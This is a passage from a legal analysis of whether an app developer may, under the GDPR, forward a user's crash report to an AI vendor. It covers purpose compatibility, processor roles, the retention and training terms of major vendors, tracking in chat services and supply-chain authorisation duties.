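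One part of the Hungarian judgment is doubtful. Halász reports that the court thought meeting even one of the conditions in Article 6(4) may be enough. That is hard to reconcile with the CJEU's instruction to take all five into account, and Funta and Kohlenz treat the factors as cumulative. The reading was generous to Digi, whose safeguards were poor. When the NAIH set the new fine, it pointed to a lack of adequate encryption and a vulnerability that had been known for nine years.

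Ana's developer has a stronger case than Digi did, because Ana sent her report for debugging, while Digi collected its data to provide a service and later used it for debugging. If debugging was close enough to Digi's original purpose, Use A should be an easy case. But Ana's developer is sending a note about Ben's medical appointment to another company, whereas Digi copied the data into its own database and the judges had no reason to think that the data was sensitive.

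The ruling on storage may matter more in practice. Once the developer has fixed Ana's crash, the purpose she was told about has been served. A copy left in an engineer's chat history, or in a folder an agent created, is then in the same position as Digi's forgotten database.

### Is the AI a means or a purpose?

In its guidance on agents, the AEPD treats an agent as a means of processing personal data and concludes that using one "is not a purpose in itself", so it asks for no new legal basis where an agent adds no processing. It thinks an agent can even reduce processing, for example by keeping an employee's cookies away from the websites the agent visits. It accepts that complex systems need some extra processing for cybersecurity, which can rest on legitimate interests if it is necessary and proportionate.

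Funta and Kohlenz reach a similar view from the text of Article 5(1)(b). They conclude that a change in the technical or organisational circumstances doesn't breach purpose limitation if the purpose stays the same. The phrase "in a manner that is incompatible" could suggest that a new way of processing is a problem in itself, but they reject that reading.

This is persuasive up to a point. The purpose of Use A is to find out why Ana's app crashed, and it would be strange if that purpose changed depending on whether an engineer, a script or a language model looked for the cause.

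One objection is that using an AI tool rarely leaves everything else unchanged. When the developer sends Ana's report to an AI vendor, a new company receives at least one new copy and decides or agrees how long to keep it. All of this is processing under the GDPR, whose definition expressly includes storage and "disclosure by transmission". In Digi, even a copy made by the same company was enough. On this view, the AEPD's exception is correct but seldom applies to a developer that uses an outside vendor.

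The AEPD largely agrees. It says that introducing agents may, among other changes, bring new purposes, more types of data and retention by more companies and systems, but that none of these is inherent in using agents and that they depend on how the organisation sets the agent up. It also warns that a model used for several tasks can gather personal data from all of them in its logs, and that the impact may be greater if another company runs the model.

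Rachel Webber, a lawyer at the software company Riskonnect, is more worried about the purpose itself. In *Managing agents in the age of agentic AI*, she points out that agents break a goal into subtasks and combine data from many sources. Without tight limits, an agent can easily go beyond what the organisation originally told people, and this can change the legal basis.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because a developer can add processing without adding a purpose. A new vendor, copy and storage period show that the developer is doing more with Ana's data, but not that its reason has changed. If the vendor only looks for the bug and then deletes the report, the purpose is unchanged and the compatibility test isn't needed.

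A developer can answer the question about purpose by saying that the AI is just a tool, but the extra processing still has to satisfy the rest of the GDPR. It needs a legal basis, and if that basis is legitimate interests, the developer has to show that sending the report out is necessary and redo the balancing test with the vendor included. The developer might find that it could run a model on its own servers, or that the stack trace is enough.

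The argument also fails if the recipient has a purpose of its own. If the vendor keeps Ana's report to train its models, it is no longer using the report only to fix her crash. Whether the vendor keeps reports for training depends on its terms.

### Does the test apply to data collected on consent?

It is disputed whether a developer that collected the report on the basis of consent can use the compatibility test at all. If it can't, it must ask Ana again before using the report for anything beyond the original purpose, however closely related.

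The wording of Article 6(4) favours the developer. The controller has to carry out the test where processing for a new purpose "is not based on the data subject's consent" or on a law of the required kind. Grammatically, that refers to consent to the new use, so the developer needs the test if Ana hasn't been asked about Use C, but not if she has agreed to it. The sentence doesn't exclude data that the controller originally collected on consent.

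The opposing argument is that valid consent is specific, so Ana agrees to one purpose and by implication to no others. If the developer could extend her consent by applying five factors on its own, her choice would mean little. A supporter of the test could answer that her expectations are one of the factors, so a narrow consent already leaves little room for new uses. But the developer would make that judgement itself, at least until somebody complained.

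The CJEU's Digi judgment doesn't resolve what happens after consent. The court repeated the wording of Article 6(4), but the company had collected its data to perform contracts, so the judges didn't have to decide the question.

The EDPB's *Guidelines 01/2020 on processing personal data in the context of connected vehicles* (2021) take a strict position in a related area, data that companies read from cars. Reading this data usually requires consent under Article 5(3) of the ePrivacy Directive. According to *The EDPB guidelines on connected cars*, a commentary by the law firm Clifford Chance, any further use of the data also requires informed consent, and a company can't rely on the compatibility test alone. A summary of the draft guidelines on JD Supra, a website for law firms' articles, indicates that the rule also covers data collected under one of the exceptions in Article 5(3).

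The EDPB's reasoning about connected cars carries over easily to note-taking apps. Its *Connected vehicles & mobility data* (2026), a short summary for organisations, describes a connected car as terminal equipment, "just like a computer or a smartphone". Ana's report comes from her laptop, so Article 5(3) covers it too. If the EDPB applied the same rule to crash reports, a developer would need fresh consent for every new purpose. Relying on legitimate interests under the GDPR wouldn't help, because the rule depends on how the developer obtained the data.

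Industry groups objected to the draft. DIGITALEUROPE (2020), a trade association for technology companies, complained that it would forbid any further processing under Article 6(4) and leave companies with only consent and contract as legal bases. EATA, an alliance of carmakers and telecoms companies, argued that a service provider can't ask every user for consent because it usually knows who bought the service but not who is driving. Developers have a similar problem with crash reports that don't include an e-mail address, because they can't contact the sender.

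The developer has the better argument on the text of Article 6(4), and the EDPB's guidelines aren't binding. But the EDPB consists of the authorities that would handle Ana's complaint. A developer that collects reports on the basis of consent, or reads them from users' devices, would be wise to ask users again before using the reports for a new purpose.

### The four uses compared

If the test is available, the developer collected Ana's report lawfully, and the vendor in Uses A to C acts only on the developer's instructions, the five factors would apply roughly as follows.

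| | A: finding the cause of one crash | B: sorting all reports by cause | C: keeping reports as test cases for the developer's own AI tool | D: the vendor training a general model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Link to "fix this problem"** | Same purpose | Close: grouping helps engineers find the fault behind Ana's crash | Weak: the tool may help with other crashes later | Almost none |
| **Context and expectations** | Ana expects someone to look for the fault, though perhaps not an AI vendor | She could expect the developer to compare similar crashes | She would expect the developer to be finished with her report after the fix | She has no relationship with the vendor and no reason to expect this |
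| **Nature of the data** | Her name and Ben's appointment may be in the report but rarely help | The stack trace is usually enough | Personal details stay in the test set unless someone removes them | Personal and health details could enter the training data |
| **Consequences** | Small if the vendor deletes the report; Ana may get a fix | Small; may speed up a fix | More people see the report over time, and a leak stays possible | Hard to predict and hard to reverse |
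| **Safeguards that would help** | Send only what is needed; delete after diagnosis | Group by stack trace; leave out names and log text | Replace real details with invented ones; set a deletion date | Remove personal details first, but the developer loses control afterwards |
| **Result** | Not a new purpose, so the test isn't needed | Probably compatible | Doubtful, and probably incompatible if the report is kept as Ana sent it | Incompatible; needs separate consent |

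Use B passes mainly because it is closely linked to the original purpose. Engineers often can't understand one crash without seeing others like it, and Ana benefits if hers is common. The result would change if the developer used the groups for something else, such as working out which customers complain most.

There is some doubt about whether a compatible new purpose needs its own legal basis. Recital 50 indicates that it doesn't. Funta and Kohlenz argue that it does, because compatibility and lawfulness are separate requirements, and in Digi the CJEU repeated that all processing must satisfy one of the conditions in Article 6. The safe course for a developer that relies on legitimate interests is to include Use B in its assessment from the start, which takes little extra work.

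Use C is the hardest to judge. The best argument for it comes from Digi, which also used real customer data for testing. If the developer's AI tool will debug the same app, Ana may benefit the next time it crashes. But Digi was correcting errors in a system that served the customers whose data it copied, and those tests had an end. A test set for an AI tool is useful for as long as the developer keeps improving the tool, so it has no natural deletion date. The developer could also easily reproduce the crash with an invented file path and note instead, and the test would usually work just as well.

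Use D fails on nearly every factor. Deleting the report from the vendor's servers afterwards doesn't remove what the model has learned from it. Even separate consent from Ana wouldn't cover the lines about Ben.

Funta and Kohlenz argue that each new use of a report must be compared with the original purpose, "fix this problem", because Articles 5(1)(b) and 6(4) both refer to the purposes for which the controller collected the data. On their reading, a developer can't justify using reports as training data by getting there in small steps, from fixing crashes to sorting reports, then to building a test set, then to training. If each use were compared only with the one before it, the controller could change the basis for comparison at every step.

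Another possible route is the exception in Article 5(1)(b), which treats scientific research and statistical purposes as compatible if the controller applies the Article 89 safeguards, such as pseudonymisation. A developer that only counts how many crashes have each cause could probably rely on this for Use B. The exception is much less promising for Uses C and D. Funta and Kohlenz, who write mainly about sales data, think that using advanced techniques doesn't make a commercial project scientific. They point out that if all data-driven innovation counted as research, most commercial analytics would escape purpose limitation.

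### How close the existing decisions come

Digi shows that debugging can be compatible with providing a service, but the judges weren't considering an AI or an outside recipient.

Another Hungarian decision does involve AI. According to the law firm CMS's *Hungary data authority issues heavy fine for the use of AI*, the NAIH fined a bank 250 million forints for analysing recordings of customer service calls with software that detected keywords and the speaker's emotional state. The bank used the results to monitor the quality of calls, prevent complaints and rate its staff's work. The NAIH found breaches of several principles, including purpose limitation. It also ordered the bank to stop analysing its clients' emotions, according to the EDPB's *Data protection issues arising in connection with the use of Artificial Intelligence*.

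Neither case concerned a developer that forwards a user's diagnostic report to an AI vendor, so both are useful only by analogy. Digi's tests served the customers whose data it copied. The bank's software assessed callers and the staff who answered, which had little to do with why people had called. An AI that reads Ana's report to find the bug is much closer to Digi's tests. If it also scored how annoyed she sounded in her notes, that would be closer to what the bank did.

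## Does the AI vendor work for the developer or for itself?

An AI vendor that reads Ana's report only to find the bug she reported is working for the developer and is a processor under the GDPR. If the vendor also uses the report for its own purposes, such as training a model to sell, it is a controller for that use and can still be a processor for the debugging.

Contracts usually call the vendor a processor of its business customers' data, but under the EDPB's Guidelines 07/2020 on the concepts of controller and processor, the vendor's role depends on who actually makes the decisions about that data.

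### Why a processor needs no legal basis of its own

A developer that sends reports to a processor generally needs no legal basis beyond the one it already has for processing them. The EDPB reasons that a processor serves the controller's interest, so the lawfulness of the processor's work derives from the controller's. Article 4(10) of the GDPR supports this by excluding processors from its definition of "third party", which in this respect puts a hired vendor in much the same position as the developer's own engineers.

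When the GDPR took effect, some German lawyers argued that handing data to a processor is itself processing and so also needs a legal basis. Their argument makes little practical difference to Ana's developer, because any balancing test has to include the vendor either way.

### What the contract has to contain

Article 28(3) requires a binding contract that describes the work: its subject, duration, nature and purpose, the types of personal data and the categories of people concerned. For crash reports, those categories should include bystanders like Ben as well as the app's users. The contract must also commit the vendor to:

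- use the data only on the developer's documented instructions, unless EU or national law requires something else
- bind everyone who handles the data to confidentiality
- take appropriate security measures
- follow the GDPR's rules on engaging subprocessors
- help the developer answer requests from people like Ana
- help the developer with security, breach notifications and impact assessments
- delete or return the data when the service ends, as the developer chooses, unless EU or national law requires storage
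- give the developer the information it needs to check all this, and allow audits

Few developers can negotiate these terms with a large AI company. The EDPB accepts that a vendor may offer a standard contract, but a developer that signs one is responsible for its terms and cannot use weak bargaining power to justify accepting unlawful ones.

### How a processor becomes a controller

The EDPB says the controller must decide the "essential means" of processing but can leave practical details to the processor. The essential means include which data to use, whose data to use, how long to keep it and who may see it. An AI vendor can therefore choose its servers and encryption software, but it goes beyond a processor's role if it decides for its own reasons to keep Ana's report for five years.

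Under Article 28(10), a processor that breaches the GDPR by determining the purposes and means of processing counts as a controller for that processing. It then needs its own legal basis, must tell people what it is doing and must answer their requests. It remains a processor for the rest of its work.

The developer is now disclosing Ana's report to another controller, so it needs a legal basis for the disclosure and a purpose compatible with "fix this problem". A contract that lets the vendor reuse the report doesn't meet these requirements, since it only shows that the developer agreed.

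### Which of the vendor's uses fit the role

A vendor that trains a general model (Use D) is working for itself, because it chooses the purpose and sells the result to others. A vendor that trains a model for the developer alone can be working for the developer, if the developer asks for the training and controls the result. Since March 2023, OpenAI has not trained on data sent through its API, the interface that lets a customer's software call its models, unless the customer opts in. Anthropic doesn't train on business customers' data by default, but it makes exceptions for those that join its Development Partner Program, opt in or send feedback.

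It is disputed whether a vendor monitors for abuse on the developer's behalf or its own. OpenAI keeps logs, which may include prompts and responses, for up to 30 days by default to enforce its usage policies. A vendor can argue that this keeps the service secure, which is part of a processor's job. But the vendor writes those policies and enforces them partly for its own protection. OpenAI also reserves the right to keep the logs longer if this is "reasonably necessary to protect our services or any third party from harm", which leaves an essential decision to OpenAI. A brief automated check of Ana's report probably fits a processor's role, but open-ended storage at the vendor's discretion is much harder to reconcile with that role.

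OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a newer monitoring system, Private Safety Processing, in which automated systems look for misuse across several requests while the content stays on the customer's infrastructure or in storage encrypted with the customer's keys. OpenAI's staff see only the type of activity and its severity. If this works as described, it will be harder for a vendor to justify keeping readable copies of the content or show that staff need access to it.

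When a vendor's employees read user reports, their purpose determines whom the vendor is working for. An employee who reads Ana's report because the developer asked for technical support is working for the developer, but one who reads it to make the model more pleasant to talk to is working for the vendor. *OpenAI Reportedly Pays Contractors $50+ an Hour to Review ChatGPT Chats* (Abdullahi, 2026) summarises leaked documents obtained by the news site 404 Media. The documents describe contractors who grade ChatGPT's answers, summarise what users wanted and flag robotic phrasing. OpenAI reportedly filters the conversations for private details first, but a filter that removes names and e-mail addresses could easily leave a sentence about a medical appointment.

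Product improvement is the least settled case. If a developer's request makes the vendor's service fail, finding out why is part of providing the service. Studying thousands of customers' crash reports to design a new debugging product is closer to market research. A contract term such as "improving our services" could describe either, so a developer should ask which one it allows.

Feedback is easy to overlook because an engineer can give it with one click. If Claude misdiagnoses Ana's crash and the engineer clicks thumbs-down, Anthropic stores the entire conversation for up to five years and may train on it, even if the customer has a business account, according to the company's *Is my data used for model training?*. Anthropic first unlinks the conversation from the user's and customer's IDs, but that doesn't remove Ana's name from a file path. By reporting the fault, the engineer has turned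 Use A into Use D.

Anthropic excludes raw content from connected services, including Model Context Protocol servers, but not material that someone copied into the chat. In this respect, an agent that fetches Ana's report exposes it less than an engineer who pastes it. Owners of Anthropic's Team and Enterprise plans can also turn off the feedback buttons.

Legal holds, or duties to preserve data for a court case, fit the processor role only if EU or member state law imposes them. Article 28(3) of the GDPR makes no exception for other countries' laws. Under Article 48, a non-EU court's order is enforceable in the EU only if it is based on an international agreement, though the GDPR's other grounds for transferring data abroad may still apply. An American vendor can therefore be bound by a US order that its European customers never instructed it to follow.

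### When a vendor may reuse the data

The French data protection authority, the CNIL, published guidance in January 2022 on processors that want to reuse a customer's data for their own purposes. It allows this under several conditions:

- The customer must authorise the reuse in writing, and it may refuse.
- Before agreeing, the customer must check that this particular reuse is compatible with the original purpose. A general permission isn't enough.
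- The customer must tell the people concerned.
- The processor becomes a controller for the reuse and must meet all of a controller's obligations, including having a legal basis.

The CNIL thinks improving a cloud service may be compatible with the original purpose if there are suitable safeguards, such as anonymising the data when the vendor doesn't need to identify people. It is much more doubtful about reuse for marketing.

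These conditions are demanding but workable. The engineer's click on the thumbs-down button may be all the permission the vendor's terms require, but it doesn't meet these conditions, because nobody has assessed compatibility or told Ana. Sentry's training setting raises a similar problem, because an administrator can switch it on before anyone has done the assessment. For Use D, a developer that did the assessment properly would almost certainly have to refuse.

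### What the vendors promise

The main difference in vendors' terms is between personal and business accounts. OpenAI lets consumers decide whether it may train on their data, and doesn't train on organisations' data by default. Anthropic makes a similar distinction, and keeps consumers' data for 30 days if they decline training or five years if they allow it.

The table compares typical services. The entries for Google and Microsoft reflect their terms in 2025, so a developer should check for later changes.

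| Service | Training by default | Retention | Zero retention | Human review | What feedback changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI, personal ChatGPT** | Yes, unless the user opts out | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days | No | Reported for some chats | OpenAI may train on the whole conversation |
| **OpenAI, API** | No | Usually up to 30 days; some features keep data until the customer deletes it | With approval, for some features | Possible for flagged content | OpenAI trains only on data the customer opts in to share |
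| **Anthropic, personal Claude** | User chooses | Up to 30 days after deletion; up to five years if the user allows training | No | Possible for flagged chats and feedback | Anthropic keeps it for up to five years |
| **Anthropic, API and business plans** | No | API: up to 30 days, with exceptions | With approval, for some products | Possible for flagged chats and feedback | Anthropic keeps the whole conversation for up to five years and may train on it |
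| **Google, personal Gemini app** | Yes, unless the user turns it off | 18 months by default; up to three years for chats that people review | No | Yes, for some chats | Reviewers may see it |
| **Google, paid Gemini API** | No | 55 days for abuse monitoring | With approval | Possible for flagged content | Varies by tool |
| **Microsoft, personal Copilot** | In many countries, unless the user opts out | 18 months by default | No | Yes, for some chats | Microsoft may use it to improve its products |
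| **Microsoft, Azure OpenAI** | No | Up to 30 days for flagged content | With approval | Possible for flagged content | Doesn't apply to API calls |

GitHub, which Microsoft owns, also treats individual users and business customers differently. In April 2026, it began training on what individual users type into its coding assistant, GitHub Copilot, and what they receive back, unless they opt out. It doesn't train on the data of Copilot's business customers.

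OpenAI's "zero retention" doesn't cover all data sent to its API. The interfaces for agents, file storage and evaluations aren't eligible, and they keep data until the customer deletes it. If a developer used the evaluation interface for Use C, Ana's report would stay on OpenAI's servers until the developer deleted it. OpenAI also keeps images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material for manual review, even for customers with zero retention.

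Anthropic makes exceptions too. Under its zero-retention arrangements, it still keeps the results of its safety classifiers (automated checks for misuse) and can store content when needed to comply with the law or combat misuse. It at first offered no such arrangement for its most capable models. In June 2026, it required prompts and answers to be kept for at least 30 days.

After business customers objected, Anthropic says it is introducing an option, in phases from fall 2026, to keep the monitoring data in cloud infrastructure that the customer controls. The trade publication CX Today reported the change in September under the headline *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*. The headline overstates the change, because the data is still kept, though the customer has more say over it. CX Today sensibly advises buyers to ask whether "zero" data retention includes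 logs, metadata and safety signals, and who holds the encryption keys.

Buying the same model from a cloud company adds another set of terms. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, blocks requests to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 unless the customer has allowed AWS to share data with the model's provider. Yet Anthropic states that when customers use its most capable models through Amazon Bedrock, AWS's service for running AI models, the retained data stays in AWS. A developer would be wise to get a written explanation of how the sharing requirement fits with Anthropic's statement.

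Some long storage periods serve the customer. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, the company's Compliance API, which gives an organisation records of how its staff use Claude, stores transcripts of Claude Code sessions on users' machines for six years unless the organisation sets a shorter period. This may suit an auditor, but Ana's log lines could remain in a transcript years after an engineer fixed her crash. The vendor is a processor here, so the developer has to justify the six years under the same storage rule that Digi broke.

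### The same report in two accounts

If an engineer pastes Ana's report into a personal Claude account, the developer has no data processing agreement with Anthropic for that account. Anthropic handles the chat as a controller under its terms with the engineer, and the engineer's settings determine whether Anthropic may train on Ana's data.

The developer can't delete the chat, but it is still likely to be responsible under the GDPR because the engineer was doing the developer's work. The engineer can limit the damage by deleting the chat. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, the chat is then removed from Anthropic's back-end systems within 30 days. Deletion also keeps the chat out of future training, but doesn't undo past training.

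If the engineer sends the same report through the developer's API account, the developer has a contract that meets Article 28, and training is off. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* commits Anthropic to deleting inputs and outputs within 30 days, unless the customer controls or has agreed to longer storage, or Anthropic needs the data to enforce its usage policy or meet legal duties. The text of the report and the model's diagnosis may be the same in both cases.

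The terms that apply to a tool can depend on the account used to log in. Anthropic's consumer terms also cover Claude Code when someone logs in with a Free, Pro or Max account. Two engineers could therefore run the same agent on the same crash, with only one of them covered by the developer's protection.

### Trackers in the chat window

Pasting a report into a chat website can also expose it to companies other than the AI vendor. In September 2026, researchers at IMDEA Networks, a research institute in Madrid, released *Prompt like a Butterfly, Sting like a Tracker* (Oliveira, Sanchez and colleagues), a study of tracking in nine AI chat services. They inspected the nine websites and the eight Android apps that the providers offered, observed the software running, and compared its behavior under different cookie choices, subscription levels and sharing settings.

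The researchers identified 44 outside organisations across the services, each of which included at least one advertising or tracking service. Six of the nine websites and three of the eight apps passed on conversation addresses, titles, prompts or screenshots, often with an identifier that could link them to a user. Some trackers started only after the user accepted non-essential cookies, so an engineer who clicks "accept all" may also be making that choice for Ana.

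Even the less revealing items matter. If the chat service names a conversation "Crash opening Ana's november.db", the title alone contains personal data. Some providers let anyone with a conversation's address open it, so a tracker that received the address could read the whole conversation. Oliveira and colleagues showed that this access was possible, but not that a tracking company used it. They reported the problems to the providers and the data protection authorities.

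An earlier, larger study, *Tracking Conversations* (2026), found similar problems. It analysed the network traffic of 20 popular chatbots and found outside companies' code in 17. Some chatbots sent the full text of conversations to session-recording tools, so a crash report pasted into one of them could end up in another company's diagnostic data. When chats were in private mode, the researchers saw no content or identity reach outside companies.

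These findings concern chat websites and apps. A report sent through an API doesn't pass through a web page with trackers, which is another reason for developers to keep diagnostic reports out of chat windows. The findings also complicate the vendor's claim to be a processor if a business product runs in the same web page, because an advertising company with its own purposes isn't a subprocessor, even if the contract covers every authorised one.

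### The preservation order against OpenAI

A court can override a vendor's promise to delete data. The New York Times had sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement and wanted evidence of how often ChatGPT reproduced its articles. On May 13, 2025, a magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including those that users had asked it to delete.

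The order covered consumer ChatGPT accounts, the Team plan for small businesses and ordinary API customers, but not ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu or API customers with zero retention. OpenAI objected that the order conflicted with its privacy commitments, but a district judge upheld it in June. The duty to preserve new data ended on September 26, although OpenAI had to keep some of what it had already stored. The court later ordered OpenAI to give the plaintiffs a sample of 20 million consumer conversations with identifying details removed.

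If an engineer had pasted Ana's report into ChatGPT that summer and then deleted the chat, OpenAI would still have had a copy in its preserved logs. The same would have happened if a developer had sent the report through the API under the standard 30-day terms. OpenAI's terms allow longer storage when the law requires it, so it hadn't exactly broken its promise. But neither the developer nor Ana could have predicted that a newspaper's copyright claim would determine how long her report was kept.

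Zero retention protects better against such an order because the vendor usually has little to preserve. For a developer, this is a stronger reason to pay for it than the ordinary difference between keeping data for 30 days and not keeping it. Sending the vendor less data is even more reliable.

### Two cases about Microsoft

European authorities have examined how a large supplier of office software can exceed a processor's role, even without AI. In 2018, the Dutch Ministry of Justice and Security commissioned the consultancy Privacy Company to assess the diagnostic data that Microsoft collected from Office. The software could send between 23,000 and 25,000 types of event, and 20 to 30 engineering teams worked with the data, which sometimes included e-mail subject lines and pieces of text.

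Microsoft regarded itself as a processor for much of this data. Privacy Company disagreed, because Microsoft had decided what to collect, how long to keep it and what to use it for. It concluded that Microsoft and the government bodies using Office were joint controllers, sharing responsibility for those decisions, and that the processing had no adequate legal basis. Microsoft then changed the software and agreed to new terms with the Dutch government. From 2019, it would act as a processor and use the data only to provide, improve, update and secure the service. The terms ruled out advertising, profiling and market research.

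Allowing "improve" as a processor's purpose is generous to Microsoft, and the CNIL would probably want to look more closely at what it includes. Still, the negotiation shows that a large enough customer can get a supplier to return to the role of processor, though a company that makes a note-taking app is rarely large enough to insist on it.

In the other case, the regulator put more of the blame on the customer. In March 2024, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, found that the European Commission's use of Microsoft 365 had broken the data protection law that applies to those institutions. The Commission's contract didn't specify clearly enough which personal data Microsoft could collect and for which purposes. The EDPS also found unlawful transfers outside the EU, and ordered the Commission to fix the problems by December 9, 2024.

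The EDPS closed the case in July 2025 after the Commission changed its contract and its use of the software. The new arrangements specified the data and purposes, limited Microsoft and its subprocessors to documented instructions, and restricted transfers to listed countries. Ana's developer would face much the same task with an AI vendor. Describing the work as "analyse stack traces and error messages to find the cause of crashes" would leave the vendor much less room to use the data for other purposes than describing it as "provide AI services".

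### What the Digital Omnibus would change

The EU may soon make it easier to train AI on personal data. In November 2025, the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. One clause would recognise developing and operating AI as a potential legitimate interest, according to Digital Watch's *Proposed GDPR changes target AI development*. A company would still have to show that the processing was necessary and balance its interests against people's rights. People would have an unconditional right to object.

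The member states changed their minds about this clause. Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* reported in April 2026 that they opposed it. Tar and Newman (2026) reported in *AI systems may rely on 'legitimate interest,' EU simplification package draft says* that similar wording was back in the draft by May 21. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, agreed on its negotiating position on October 21.

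According to *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), from KIberblick, a German site about AI, the Council's new Article 88bis would let a company process personal data to develop or operate AI on the basis of legitimate interests, without consent. The balancing test and the right to object under Article 21 would still apply. Training data could contain health data and other special categories only incidentally. A company that found such data would have to delete it or, if that was technically impossible, keep it out of the model's answers and away from third parties.

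*AI* (2026), by noyb, the privacy group founded by the Austrian lawyer Max Schrems, calls the clause a "digital expropriation" and argues that companies' interests would generally prevail over people's rights. It points out that the GDPR already contains the safeguards the Council mentions, so repeating them adds no protection.

The Council's case is mainly economic. Irish minister Thomas Byrne, whose country holds the Council's presidency, expects the package to "reduce compliance costs and boost competitiveness and innovation" (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*). *Making Data Protection Fit for the Age of AI* (2026), from the think tank CERRE, welcomes the Commission's version because it would remove legal uncertainty that has held back AI development in Europe, but warns that other parts of the package could create new uncertainty.

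noyb overstates its case if the balancing test survives, as KIberblick expects, because a company could still lose that test. But noyb is right that the safeguards are thin. The Commission had proposed an unconditional right to object, whereas the one in Article 21 is generally conditional. Neither right helps someone who doesn't know that a company has their data, which is Ben's position and probably Ana's.

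None of this is law yet. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that the European Parliament should settle its position in February 2027, after which Parliament and the Council can negotiate. *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) reports that Parliament's political groups were still far apart in early October. The member states weren't unanimous either. noyb lists Germany among the supporters, but Rudl reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position. The German objections he describes mostly concern the cookie rules.

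The Council would keep those rules in Article 5(3) of the ePrivacy Directive but add more exceptions to the consent requirement. One covers the technical security of a service or device. It would be a weak basis for sending crash reports, because most crashes aren't security problems and 200 lines of log would be hard to justify on security grounds. National governments would have 24 months to put the new exceptions into their own law.

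Article 88bis would give the vendor a clearer legal basis for Use D, but a legal basis doesn't make a new purpose compatible with the old one. As KIberblick describes the clause, a processor would still have to follow its customer's instructions, so a vendor that received Ana's report through a business account would still need the developer's authorisation to train on it. The clause would matter more for the copy in the engineer's personal account, where the vendor is already a controller and the developer has no contract to enforce.

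## May a supplier pass on a business customer's logs?

Suppose that Ana uses the notes app at work. Her employer bought it for all its staff, and decides what they use it for and how long to keep their notes. The employer is then the controller for Ana's crash report, and the developer is its processor. (The developer would still be a controller for any crash data it collected for its own purposes.)

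Ana's click on Send matters much less here, because she presumably has no authority to approve new suppliers for her employer. The developer may generally pass her report to an AI vendor if two independent conditions are met: the employer has authorised that vendor in writing, and the contract between the two companies allows it.

The report could pass along a chain like this:

- Ana's employer, the controller
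- the app's developer, its processor
- Sentry, the developer's error tracker and a subprocessor
- an AI vendor such as Anthropic, if the developer uses a feature that runs the model outside Sentry's own infrastructure
- the cloud company that hosts the vendor's model

The employer has signed a contract only with the developer, but every company below it in the chain is handling the employer's data.

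### How the employer authorises a new company

Under Article 28(2) of the GDPR, a processor needs the controller's specific or general written authorisation before it engages another processor. The EDPB's *Opinion 22/2024* explains how each type should work.

With specific authorisation, the employer approves a named company for a particular task and period. If the employer doesn't answer the developer's request in time, the request counts as refused. With general authorisation, the employer approves a list of companies when it signs the contract, and the developer must give it enough time to object to later changes. If the employer doesn't object in that time, the change usually counts as approved.

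The EDPB expects a processor to actively flag each change of subprocessor. Sentry offers customers an RSS feed on its list of subprocessors, which they need a separate feed reader to read. If Sentry gives no other notice, it is hard to call this active flagging, and a developer that never subscribed can't tell Ana's employer about changes.

Datadog's *Data Processing Addendum* (2023) is a typical agreement from a company that stores and analyses logs. Datadog updates its list of subprocessors at least 30 days before appointing a new one. Customers have 15 days from the notice to object on reasonable data protection grounds. A customer that misses the deadline has authorised the subprocessor and given up its right to object. If the two sides can't resolve an objection, either may end the affected order, and Datadog refunds the unused part of the fee.

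These periods can fail when several companies in a supply chain each set one. Suppose the error tracker and the developer both give their customers 15 days to object. The tracker announces a new AI vendor on March 1, so the developer can object until March 16. If the developer takes a week to tell Ana's employer, the employer can object until March 23. If the employer objects after March 16, the developer can no longer object to the tracker, and would have to turn off the AI feature or stop using the tracker. The developer can avoid this by forwarding notices immediately and asking its suppliers for a longer period than it gives its customers.

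Article 28(4) also requires each processor to impose the same data protection obligations on any processor it engages. The wording can differ as long as the substance is the same. If the developer has promised to delete crash reports after 90 days, it can't use a tracker that always keeps them for a year.

A supplier may have to leave an AI feature off because of this rule. Under an earlier policy, *AI/ML*, Sentry disabled generative AI by default for customers in its EU region if it couldn't keep the data there, and for customers with American health-data contracts if it couldn't pass on the terms those contracts require.

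### What the employer has to know about the chain

The Danish authority asked the EDPB whether a controller must identify every company in the chain or only those its processor hires directly. The EDPB answered that the controller must identify all of them. The employer should have each company's name, address, contact person and a description of its work readily available at all times, however low the risk. The developer should provide this information without being asked and keep it up to date.

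The EDPB's reasons are mostly practical. If Ana asks who received her report, her employer has to find out without undue delay. If the AI vendor suffers a data breach, the employer has to react quickly. If a company in the middle of the chain becomes insolvent or stops answering, the employer must be able to contact the next company directly.

Article 28(1) allows a controller to use only processors that offer "sufficient guarantees" that they will protect the data properly, and the EDPB applies this to the whole chain. So besides knowing who the companies are, the employer must always check their guarantees, as thoroughly as the risk requires. It can use questionnaires, certificates, audit reports or inspections, and must repeat the check at suitable intervals.

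The employer may start with the information the developer provides, but it needs to investigate further if that information looks incomplete or wrong, or if the processing is high-risk. For a stack trace that names nobody, a recent audit report on the AI vendor would probably be enough. For log lines that may quote notes about people's health, such as Ben's appointment, the employer should at least find out how long the vendor keeps them and who can read them.

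The employer should have a process for checking samples of the contracts between the companies below it, and should ask for a particular contract when it has doubts, for example after a breach. The EDPB doesn't require it to collect every contract. The developer has to hand over its contracts with subprocessors on request. But reading a contract is only part of the check, because it can't prove that a vendor does what it promised.

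### Is this too much to ask?

Companies disagreed about how far these duties went even before the EDPB issued its opinion, according to Freshfields. HSF Kramer's *EDPB Opinion How far down the supply chain do controller duties extend* describes the EDPB's expectations of controllers as "relatively high". Hogan Lovells notes that the EDPB issued the opinion without the public consultation it normally holds for guidelines, and thinks the opinion may have surprised both controllers and processors.

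Ana's case illustrates the burden. Sentry's list contains three of its own affiliates and eight outside companies, which have their own suppliers. That list covers one error tracker in one app, and her employer probably uses dozens of apps. A small firm can't meaningfully inspect Amazon's data centres, and a large cloud company is unlikely to change its suppliers because one customer objects.

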